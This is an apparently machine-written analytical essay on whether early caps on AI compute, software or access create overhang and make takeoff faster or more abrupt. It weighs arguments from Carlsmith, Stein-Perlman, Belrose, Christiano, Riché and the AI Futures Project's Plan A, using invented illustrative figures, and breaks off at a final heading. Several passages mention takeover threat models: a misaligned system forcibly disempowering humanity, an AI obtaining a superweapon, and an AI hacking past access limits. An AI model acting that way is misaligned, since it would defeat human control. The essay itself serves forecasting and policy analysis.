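# Whether early limits on AI capability and access to the world change the speed and shape of takeoff

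## What takeoff is, and which limits are meant

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. According to one argument, limits set before an AI system is fully developed make a sudden takeoff more likely. These limits may cap the system's capabilities or restrict its access to the world. The usual concern about such limits is overhang, meaning progress that could arrive quickly once a limit no longer applies.

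By the end of 2026 the leading AI companies were proposing such limits. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI might become, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported. Whether measures like these make the later transition smoother or rougher depends partly on which of several meanings of "sudden" one uses.

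### Speed, continuity and concentration

Writers choose different start and end points for takeoff. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) just labels them A and B, where B is a much higher and riskier level of ability than A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper, defines takeoff by milestones, from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, mostly measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The choice of definition affects whether a limit comes before or during takeoff. A rule that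 stops a laboratory just short of automated engineering comes before takeoff on the milestone definition, but may come some way into it on Davidson's.

"Fast takeoff" often covers three properties that Carlsmith keeps apart: speed, continuity and concentration. Speed is how much calendar time passes between A and B. A takeoff is discontinuous if it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. It is concentrated if one actor, possibly an AI system itself, ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else.

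The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, reports that on his scale a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. An 18-month takeoff is therefore moderate, though it would seem fast to most people living through it.

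Two invented curves show that a smooth takeoff can be faster than one with a sudden jump. On both, takeoff runs from a score of 100, which represents human-level research ability, to 1,600, four doublings later. On curve A, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the two doublings just before takeoff took 12 months and 9 months. On curve B, the score doubles every 24 months, as it always has, except that one new technique raises it from 200 to 800 within one month.

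| Capability score | Curve A: months since takeoff began | Curve B: months since takeoff began |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 400 | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| 800 | 15.6 | 25 |
| 1,600 | 18.5 | 49 |

Curve A is fast but has no jump. Anyone who had noticed its shrinking doubling times could have predicted the rest of the curve. Curve B takes more than twice as long, but it includes a jump in which four years of ordinary progress happen in one month.

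Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Suppose an observer of curve A had seen only the 9-month doubling and assumed it would stay constant. That observer would have expected takeoff to last 36 months, and might well describe 18 months as a break. Similarly, if a cap holds capability flat for two years and capability then returns within a few months to where it would have been, the return is a jump relative to the flat years but only catch-up relative to the longer trend. Claims that limits "cause a discontinuity" are hard to assess without a stated baseline.

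Writers in the debate combine these properties in different ways. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, sorts several well-known writers by whether they expect an "intelligence explosion" (AI accelerating AI progress until growth is close to vertical) and whether they expect a discontinuity apart from that acceleration. It classifies Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as expecting both, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as expecting only the explosion. It classifies the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither, although on his view the world economy would come to double every few weeks or months. Someone can therefore expect no discontinuity and still expect change that most people would find alarmingly fast.

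Concentration is less closely tied to the other two. Davidson points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, and so probably means fewer relevant actors. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows that progress could also accelerate everywhere at once, in which case nobody pulls ahead. A discontinuity concentrates power more reliably, since one project presumably reaches it first. Limits can also affect concentration directly. A cap that binds only the leading laboratory lets its rivals narrow the gap, whatever its effect on the field's overall speed.

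### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the growth of AI's capabilities, from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's effect on the world. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be fast while the other is slow. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy, and those barriers wear away over decades, a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. Impact takeoff can also be fast when capabilities takeoff is slow. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic impact until a misaligned system suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity.

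A milder version can happen without a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 10 points on some test every quarter for a year, and the laboratory releases nothing until the year is over. The technology improves steadily, and the laboratory's staff see four gains of 10 points, but the public has to adapt to a single jump of 40. The internal-public gap, which is the difference between the best model inside a developer and the best model the public can use, grows from zero to 40 points over the year and closes on the day of release.

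Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in which a capability first exists, then enters widely used products, and later shifts productivity, employment or the balance of power. The time between stages varies enormously. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. These varying delays make it hard for an outside observer to measure takeoff. Davidson's economic measure of impact is the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%, and he concedes that such signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do.

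### Capability limits and access limits

A capability limit is a rule or choice that stops a system, or the whole field, from becoming more able. For example, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of a training run from November to January. The delay applied to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines another limit, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

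An access limit restricts which networks, tools, users, laboratories and markets a system of given ability can reach. Carlsmith treats this as controlling a system's circumstances rather than its capabilities, and gives the example of a computer without internet access. Developers can also withhold a finished model from customers. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

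Capability limits and access limits are easy to confuse in public argument. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everybody could go on using today's. That would be a strict capability limit with no access limit, but people who hear "slow down AI" often imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. Access limits can also depend on limited capability. Carlsmith compares an AI system to a contractor who is kept away from the company bank account, which works only as long as the contractor isn't good enough at hacking to get in anyway.

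Some measures limit both access and capability. Parekh reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait is an access limit in form, because the model already exists and only one use of it is barred, but its purpose is to slow the growth of capability.

"Early" means before the system, or the technology, reaches the ability at which takeoff begins. An early limit could be a restriction on a single system during training, or a treaty covering the whole field, signed years before anyone automates AI research. Amodei, as quoted by Tech Trenches, thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. If he is right, Anthropic's delay is early, though perhaps not by much. The cap that Altman and Brockman proposed on how far AI may exceed humans is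 not early, because it would only start to constrain anything once takeoff was under way.

The phrase "locking in" is also ambiguous. Locking in an AI system's access at an early stage may mean restricting it, or it may equally mean fixing wide access early, by connecting weak systems to the internet, businesses and the public as a settled policy, so that stronger successors inherit the same connections. Fixing wide access early could spread the effects of AI over many small steps, or it could give a much more able system immediate access to all of them. Both readings are relevant to how takeoff goes, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

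### Compute and research feedback

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. It affects takeoff in two ways. More compute for training produces a more able model, and more compute for running models allows more copies to run. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Davidson roughly estimates that ten chips, at $10 an hour in total, would match one human brain, because a chip that rents for $1 an hour performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and a standard mid-range estimate for the brain is 10<sup>15</sup>. How much ability a given amount of compute produces also depends on software, so a limit on one input need not stop the others. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a laboratory that slows or pauses has more compute when it reaches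 each later level of capability than it would otherwise have had at that level.

Research feedback is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* starts with a world without it, where past progress doesn't help future progress and the field moves at a constant rate. It then adds coding assistants that help researchers a little, then tools that help them more, then near-human systems that do most of the work. With these additions, the early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the late stages take much less. None of this requires a single program rewriting itself. Carlsmith reserves "recursive self-improvement" for that case, and notes that either kind of feedback can peter out instead of exploding. A limit that keeps AI out of the research process weakens the feedback directly, while a cap on training does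 so less directly, by holding researchers' tools at their present quality.

### Three answers

Altman has been the most influential advocate of the view that limits cause a jump. In 2023 he argued that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case without fully endorsing it, and extends it to both kinds of limit. On this view, a moratorium on large training runs adds directly to the overhang, and withholding powerful systems from use may only mean that someone else deploys similar ones later, in a bigger step. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* describes a more extreme version for limits on access, in which economic growth is lower than expected until an AI obtains a superweapon or some comparable means of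 influence. But some people who worry that limits will backfire don't want to hurry either. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that pausing software progress and investing more money early have similar effects on takeoff speed, and counts both as potentially harmful.

Many of the people now asking for limits expect them to slow takeoff. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei considers such a pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks for waiting periods instead. In the summary *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless humanity chose to go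 slower, which assumes that the choice is available. The policy writer Anton Leicht agrees partly with this group and partly with Altman. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours "pacing", or continuously choosing how fast development proceeds, but thinks it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position.

Finally, limits might make little difference. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its model, a superior intelligence gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times when the remaining problems are easy, because even an agent acting at random soon finds something productive to do. Great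 intelligence helps more when there are many possibilities and the evidence is noisy, but in physical fields at least, somebody still has to run the experiments. If experiments set the pace, a cap on intelligence changes it less than one might think. This applies less to AI research itself, where many experiments run on chips. Tech Trenches reaches a similar conclusion out of distrust, because nobody outside Anthropic can check that its six-week delay happened. Gradualists, who expect AI capability and its effects to grow without large jumps, even if quickly, can accept that limits make little difference or hold that they slow takeoff.

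## How a capability limit could lead to a jump

The case that a capability limit leads to a jump is short. Gradual progress lets developers find and fix mistakes while AI systems are still fairly simple. A pause swaps this for sudden progress, in which a much more powerful system arrives all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* puts the argument in roughly this form. It depends on four premises:

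1. While the limit holds, what developers could achieve without it keeps growing.
2. The limit ends suddenly.
3. Developers can then use the stored potential quickly.
4. Nothing else, such as safety research, law or public understanding, has adapted in the meantime.

A jump needs the first three. The fourth explains why a jump would be worse than the same progress spread over several years.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman examines the overhang argument as it applies to a cap on training compute, which he considers the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang. He defines overhang as how much leading labs could quickly gain, especially by scaling up training, if they chose to and the rules let them. One can therefore measure it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

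### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, though not wildly unrealistic. Suppose the compute available to a leading laboratory for its largest training run grows fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Sarma and colleagues give for recent growth. A rule keeps its training runs at today's level for two years. By then, the laboratory could use 16 times (4 × 4) as much compute as the rule permits. The rule lapses, and the laboratory closes the gap in three months.

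Fourfold annual growth is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. A sixteenfold rise is 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a rise of that size in three months is a rate of 4.8 orders of magnitude a year, eight times the usual one. The laboratory still ends up with less compute than it would have had without the cap, because compute would also have grown during those three months, reaching 4<sup>2.25</sup>, or roughly 22.6, times the starting level.

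The result depends heavily on how much of the gap closes.

| In the three months after the cap | Compute at month 27 (start = 1) | Growth rate compared with usual | Months behind the uncapped path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sixteenfold gap closes | 16 | 8 times | 3 |
| Half of it closes, in orders of magnitude | 4 | 4 times | 15 |
| Growth resumes at the old rate | 1.4 | the same | 24 |

These figures are for compute, and sixteen times the compute does not make a model sixteen times as capable. On this arithmetic, a cap never puts the laboratory ahead of the uncapped path, but it can compress most of two years' growth in compute into one season.

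### Growth behind the cap

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a realistic pause would not restrict hardware research, because graphics chips have many other uses in consumer electronics, commerce and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued during a pause, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. All that extra computing power would become available for training as soon as the pause ended.

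Over a two-year pause, however, Belrose's rate gives an improvement of only about 1.7 times. A sixteenfold gap in two years would also require companies to keep buying many more chips every year, including chips they are not allowed to use for their largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they would.

Critics of the overhang argument think companies would buy far fewer chips under a cap. AI progress has sped up chip manufacture and led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants to supply nearby data centres. A cap removes part of the reason for this investment, so it reduces the overhang as well as slowing progress. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* discusses the general point in its section "Progress Begets Progress". In the example, if the cap cut growth in usable compute from fourfold to twofold a year, the gap after two years would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold.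 Closing it in three months would mean growth at four times the usual rate instead of eight times.

The best reply is that training the largest models is only one use of AI chips. Video games paid for the development of graphics chips long before language models did, and companies would still want hardware to run the models they already have. Demand may also exceed supply by so much that chipmakers could lose some of it and still sell everything they make. In April 2026, PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* reported the lead's guess that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. This is only one person's estimate, and the gap couldn't grow that fast for long, but it suggests that a cap on training alone would leave plenty of buyers.

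The strength of the chip-demand objection therefore depends on what the limit covers. A cap on the largest training runs leaves most other reasons to buy chips in place, while a ban on building data centres removes many of them. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would impose such a ban. Leicht opposes the bill and says such a ban would crash the AI market, but a crash would also leave far less hardware available when the ban ended. Stein-Perlman thinks some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, clearly don't create overhang.

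Software can also improve while compute is capped. In a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Two years at that pace would cut the compute needed to one eighth. Carlsmith expects the pace to drop during a pause, since fewer people would work on making AI more capable and they would have less compute for experiments. But he points out that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips.

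A cap might even lead to software improvements that would not happen otherwise. Researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for techniques that make good use of it, while those with a fixed amount have more reason to look for drastic savings. If some of those savings also worked at larger scale, the eventual jump would be bigger. Stein-Perlman doubts that a cap would speed up algorithmic research, because laboratories would have to be doing much less of it now than they could, and he sees no good reason why they would be. His doubt applies better to the amount of research than to its direction, which a cap could change even if the amount stayed the same.

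### How the cap ends

Stein-Perlman argues that a cap can cause rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly reverses or evades it and progress can then return largely to where it would have been. If the cap is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what laboratories could do without it.

A ceiling on compute could disappear suddenly in many ways. It might expire on a fixed date, or end when some condition is met. A government might repeal it after attitudes to AI change, or after a "Sputnik moment" in which a rival country appears to pull ahead. A court might find it illegal. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advises people who propose ceilings to decide in advance what comes after them. He prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs, to a ceiling that ends with nothing to follow it.

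Belrose doubts that governments would phase out a pause in an orderly way. On this account, some countries would stay out of the pause and use the time to catch up. Pressure to lift the pause would then grow in the countries that had joined, and the timing would become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Even a careful phase-out would not fully prevent a jump, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

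That last point is correct, but the effect can be modest. Suppose the government in the example lifts the cap gradually over two years instead of all at once. To rejoin the uncapped path by the end of the fourth year, compute must grow 256-fold in two years instead of the usual four. That is twice the usual growth rate, compared with eight times after a sudden end. This is still a long speed-up, but a society that can cope with the usual pace is much more likely to cope with double that pace than with eight times.

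In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky also treats the durability of a pause as important. He would be hopeful about protective measures after a moratorium even if it did nothing to slow hardware, because the moratorium would signal internationally how serious the threat was. He distinguishes this from a pause made by executive order, with patchy enforcement and no effect on hardware, that the next party in power would probably overturn. The overhang argument applies to this second kind of pause about as well as it could to any, because hardware would keep improving until the pause was lifted.

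Evading a limit would not by itself produce a jump in what AI can do, as repeal might, because a rogue project would approach the frontier step by step. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developer pauses and algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a rogue project with 10% of the leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half years. Outsiders might still experience a jump if the project stayed secret until it had overtaken everybody.

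Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race carries on as before. He favours a regime that applies safety standards at each new level of capability and lets developers proceed whenever they meet them. Less potential for a jump builds up during a series of short stops than during one long one. But somebody has to judge whether developers have met the standards, and he finds it hard to see who rival countries would both trust with their technical secrets.

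### Using the stored compute

Stein-Perlman gives two simple models of what happens when a laboratory resumes work after a pause. In the first (the top row of the table), the laboratory can catch up with an underlying curve of progress. In the second (the bottom row), progress resumes at the old rate, so the pause delays everything by its full length. He believes the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

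One way to judge how quickly laboratories could make up lost ground is to ask how good GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been if somebody had spent the same compute in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute is what matters, and laboratories could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, they would first have to make the other advances of the intervening years. Stein-Perlman asks the same question about a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about 500 times the estimated size of GPT-4's. No laboratory went straight to that size, though it is unclear why one with enough money couldn't have.

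Laboratories learn by doing, so a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations goes better if the same people did one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. Better models also speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and generate useful data through conversations with users. A laboratory misses some of these benefits while it is under a cap. Stein-Perlman therefore concludes that fully catching up after the cap ends is even less realistic than it first appears. But he allows that alarming new capabilities can also turn the public and governments against AI, and a cap would postpone that reaction too.

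Money and construction time are further obstacles. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) notes that the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times more, and nobody knows what it would achieve. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. On the same arithmetic, a sixteenfold increase would cost around $160 billion. The largest technology companies could fund that between them, but they could not build the data centres in three months.

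The three-month catch-up in the example is possible only if companies have already bought, installed and powered the chips while the cap still applied. They would do that only if running existing models, or some other permitted use, paid for the hardware. Critics can therefore combine the objections about chip demand and construction time. If the cap discourages companies from buying chips, there is less computing capacity to release when the cap is lifted, and the missing capacity takes years to build.

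A defender of the argument can answer that some of the potential can be realized without a new training run. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay observes that GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 graphics processors for training but can run on about eight. The hardware that trains one such model could therefore run more than a thousand copies. A cap on training doesn't restrict the number of copies, which grows as chips accumulate. Belrose similarly argues that better hardware would strengthen existing models during a pause by letting them try out more ideas and check their own work. But this progress happens while the cap is still in force, so it reduces what the cap can achieve and leaves less progress to come in a rush afterwards.

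### What everyone else does in the meantime

How bad are two years of no progress followed by two years' worth at once, compared with two years of steady progress? Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at 16 times today's training compute, and that safety research is most productive once models come within a factor of four of that level.

Without a cap, the laboratory enters this last stretch at month 12 and reaches the dangerous level at month 24, so researchers get a year with the most informative models. With the cap and a full catch-up, the laboratory reaches the dangerous level at month 27, but the last stretch takes only six weeks. The cap adds three months overall but removes ten and a half of the most useful ones. If each month of the last stretch is worth more than about 1.3 earlier months, the cap does harm. If only half the gap closes and growth then returns to normal,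 the laboratory reaches the dangerous level at month 39, 15 months later than without the cap, and the last stretch still takes a full year. Whether the cap helps depends much more on how complete the catch-up is than on how one values early and late months.

Belrose places very little value on early months of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They produced theory and philosophical argument, and Belrose thinks that at best very little of it helped. Belrose expects a pause to bring back these conditions, since researchers could test ideas only on models they already know how to align. The comparison is imperfect because a pause today would leave researchers with every model built so far, whereas before 2020 they had none. Carlsmith thinks the first few years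 of extra time would be the most valuable for alignment research, provided that the rules allowed work on real AI systems, including work done by AI systems.

Carlsmith nevertheless counts overhangs among the ways restraint can backfire, because they could harm a civilisation that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress. Stein-Perlman distinguishes adaptation by safety researchers from adaptation by the wider public. Researchers can learn from a powerful model without its general release, as long as the laboratory gives them access. The public adapts mostly by using AI, although frightening demonstrations can also help. A cap on training that leaves existing models in use therefore hinders public adaptation less than the argument implies. People would have two more years to get used to the current models and write laws for them, but they would not get that extra time with the next ones.

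*Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects to the structure of the reasoning. Slowing down directly gains time, and the rebound is a side effect, so anyone who claims that a pause is harmful overall has to show that the rebound outweighs the time gained. The piece allows that this sometimes happens, but recommends starting from the assumption that it doesn't. This seems a reasonable place to start, although the size of the rebound still has to be settled by evidence. Stein-Perlman doubts that good historical comparisons exist, while Heninger (2023) looked for some in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*.

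### Holding back a training method

An unused technique can create an overhang, just as unused compute can. Christiano (2023) makes this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards aligning more advanced systems. Some people in AI safety later complained that it had made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer.

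Christiano replies that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI systems for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Slowing the growth of training runs has a similar effect, because spending starts from a lower level and has more room to rise quickly later. He would much rather training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since developers who already spend a lot can't increase their spending as fast. Overall, he expects these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

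In a separate exchange, Christiano said he finds it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring forward the overall timeline by only roughly half a year, because other things, such as training people and building products, take time regardless. Holding AI back by a year would likewise delay the timeline by only half a year, because faster progress later would make up the rest. If years close to dangerous AI are twice as valuable as years now, the year gained now and the half year lost later cancel out. He thinks faster progress probably went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, but that it does less harm than one would guess without taking overhang into account.

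OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the closest thing to a test. Christiano attributes its impact to a large gap between people's beliefs about what language models could do and their actual abilities. He thinks this gap would have disappeared by the release of GPT-4 anyway. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who thinks RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, estimates 8 to 16 weeks. He also points to the early Bing chatbot, which seems to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable.

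ChatGPT shows that public beliefs about AI can lag behind its capabilities and then change abruptly. It is weaker evidence that capability itself jumps as a result, since even Habryka's estimate is under four months. Also, no limit had been holding language models back. Christiano says that RLHF is a particularly bad thing to try to delay, because the idea is fairly obvious and developers can adopt it quickly once they want to. Data centres take much longer to build, so his argument is strongest for bans on simple techniques and weaker for limits on hardware.

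### Reducing one overhang enlarges another

Maxime Riché's illustrative model of how a pause might backfire includes three overhangs at once. In the model, AI capability is the sum of the logarithms of three things: the money invested in training, the computing power each dollar buys, and how much capability software gets out of that computing power. Each has an upper limit, and its overhang is how far it can still rise. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level.

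Because the total is fixed, less progress from one source means more must come from the others before takeoff can begin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeoff requires 12 orders of magnitude of progress, and that money, hardware and software would normally supply four each. If a pause holds software to two, money and hardware have to supply ten. Takeoff then starts later, but with two more orders of magnitude of software improvement left to make. Riché assumes that software has the largest overhang and that AI researchers would use it up fastest, since improving software doesn't require building factories, so the pause makes takeoff faster once it starts.

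Higher spending also increases the number of AI copies that can work on improving software, because a more expensive supercomputer can run more copies of a model once it has finished training it. Riché estimates that a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies. When companies use up the investment overhang three times faster before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year with this effect included, and from 25.5 to 28 without it. Riché warns that the absolute numbers mean very little and that only the relative increases matter.

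The bookkeeping is useful because it shows that a policy can't be judged by its effect on a single overhang. Using up spare compute early, as Altman recommends, may leave more software improvement for later. But the conclusions follow from assumptions that Riché chose partly by hand, in 33 hours of work, and Riché warns that the post may be wrong in important ways. In the model, heavy early investment makes no difference if there is plenty of time before takeoff, because companies would have reached maximum spending anyway.

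Two readers raised further problems. One pointed out that the investment overhang grows as the world produces more chips, so spending early gives it less time to grow. Riché's model leaves out this benefit. The other noted that technical constraints set the speed of takeoff only when nobody is in control of it. Developers or governments who could still enforce a limit at that point might go far more slowly than the technology allowed, however much potential had built up.

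## Freezing software while chips accumulate, or the reverse

Limits on AI can hold back software while chips accumulate, or cap compute while software improves. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to hold software back for about a decade while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing. One critic replied that the plan probably froze the wrong thing.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this plan Plan A, and recommends it rather than predicting it. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their three coauthors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

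Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan to Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, when AI is close to automating AI research, the United States and China agree to keep that research from accelerating out of control. Companies must publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, so that each government can check on the other and companies elsewhere can catch up. AI keeps improving, but mostly because developers train larger models on more chips. By the mid-2030s it outperforms top human experts. Countries then pause at that level, put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, and go further only once they know how to do so safely.

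Life would still change quickly during the pause. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Software doesn't stand completely still either, so "freezing software" describes the plan's aim better than its likely result. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project accepts that some algorithmic progress will happen, partly because nobody could solve alignment without producing some. It hopes the publication rule will discourage the rest, since a company gains less from a discovery it can't keep to itself. A commenter reports that one of the authors has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, not transparency.

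Plan A would build up an overhang of compute, as its authors know. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if companies were one year away from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra compute might cut the remaining time to a month. The plan therefore includes a way of destroying the extra compute. The dispute is over whether this would work, and whether a different kind of freeze would leave less compute to destroy.

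### The dry tinder argument

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study and guide it. Rodriguez credits Tom Davidson, whose estimates of takeoff speed appeared earlier, with the main criticisms and the accompanying alternative.

By the plan's figures, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 orders of magnitude, so by the start of 2033 there is about 100 times as much compute as when the software pause began. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add another 1.9, or roughly another hundredfold.

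According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, because compute would have grown a hundredfold and made the explosion about 25 times faster (5 × 5). If the deal failed in 2040, compute would have grown 10,000-fold, making the explosion about 625 times faster (5<sup>4</sup>), which Forethought rounds to 600. It would then take 14 hours.

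The arithmetic is correct, but the 2040 figure uses the middle of a range. If compute grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude in each of the last six years, the speed-up would be about 240 times, and if it grew by 0.3, about 1,600 times.

### How much depends on the fivefold figure

A fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute means that speed grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.7. A small change in that power makes a large difference over four tenfold increases. If speed grew with the square root of compute instead, each tenfold increase would give a speed-up of only about 3.2 times, and four of them would give 100 times rather than 625.

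| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion if the deal fails in 2033 | The same if it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months (4 times faster) | 3 weeks (16 times faster) |
| 3.2 times (square root) | 5 weeks (10 times faster) | 4 days (100 times faster) |
| 5 times | 2 weeks (25 times faster) | 14 hours (625 times faster) |

Kokotajlo's example, in which a year becomes a month, is a twelvefold speed-up. If compute rises a hundredfold, this is closer to the square root, which is ten, than to the fivefold rule. His example is hardly a rival estimate, because he was speaking loosely and allowed for anything from ten to a hundred times as much compute.

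Every row of the table assumes that more compute always helps in the same proportion. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts this, because more compute can't shorten some steps. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result will take a week however many chips researchers have. Suppose this kind of waiting takes up a tenth of the year-long explosion, or about 37 days. Speeding up everything else 25 times would then shorten the explosion to about 50 days instead of two weeks. Speeding it up 625 times would shorten the explosion to about 37 days instead of 14 hours, so the second hundredfold increase in compute would save less than two weeks.

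*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes diminishing returns to parallel labour, meaning that twice as many AI researchers working side by side do less than twice as much. The fivefold figure presumably reflects something similar, or ten times the compute would give ten times the speed. But a steady discount doesn't impose a minimum time that no amount of compute can shorten, so the prediction of an explosion in a single day deserves little weight. The 2033 figure is more robust, because a takeoff of two weeks and one of seven weeks would both be over before most legislatures could pass a law.

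Another commenter thinks an intelligence explosion is not close but still considers chips the main danger. In their view, today's language models acquire deep new skills only when developers retrain them, which is too slow for an explosion. But the models attract investment that pays for an enormous stock of compute, which any later breakthrough could use immediately, even one by human researchers. Someone else replied that current models may already be good enough at technical work to design a successor without this weakness. If the first commenter is right, Plan A restrains software, the less dangerous of the two inputs.

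### Shelved algorithms and more possible defectors

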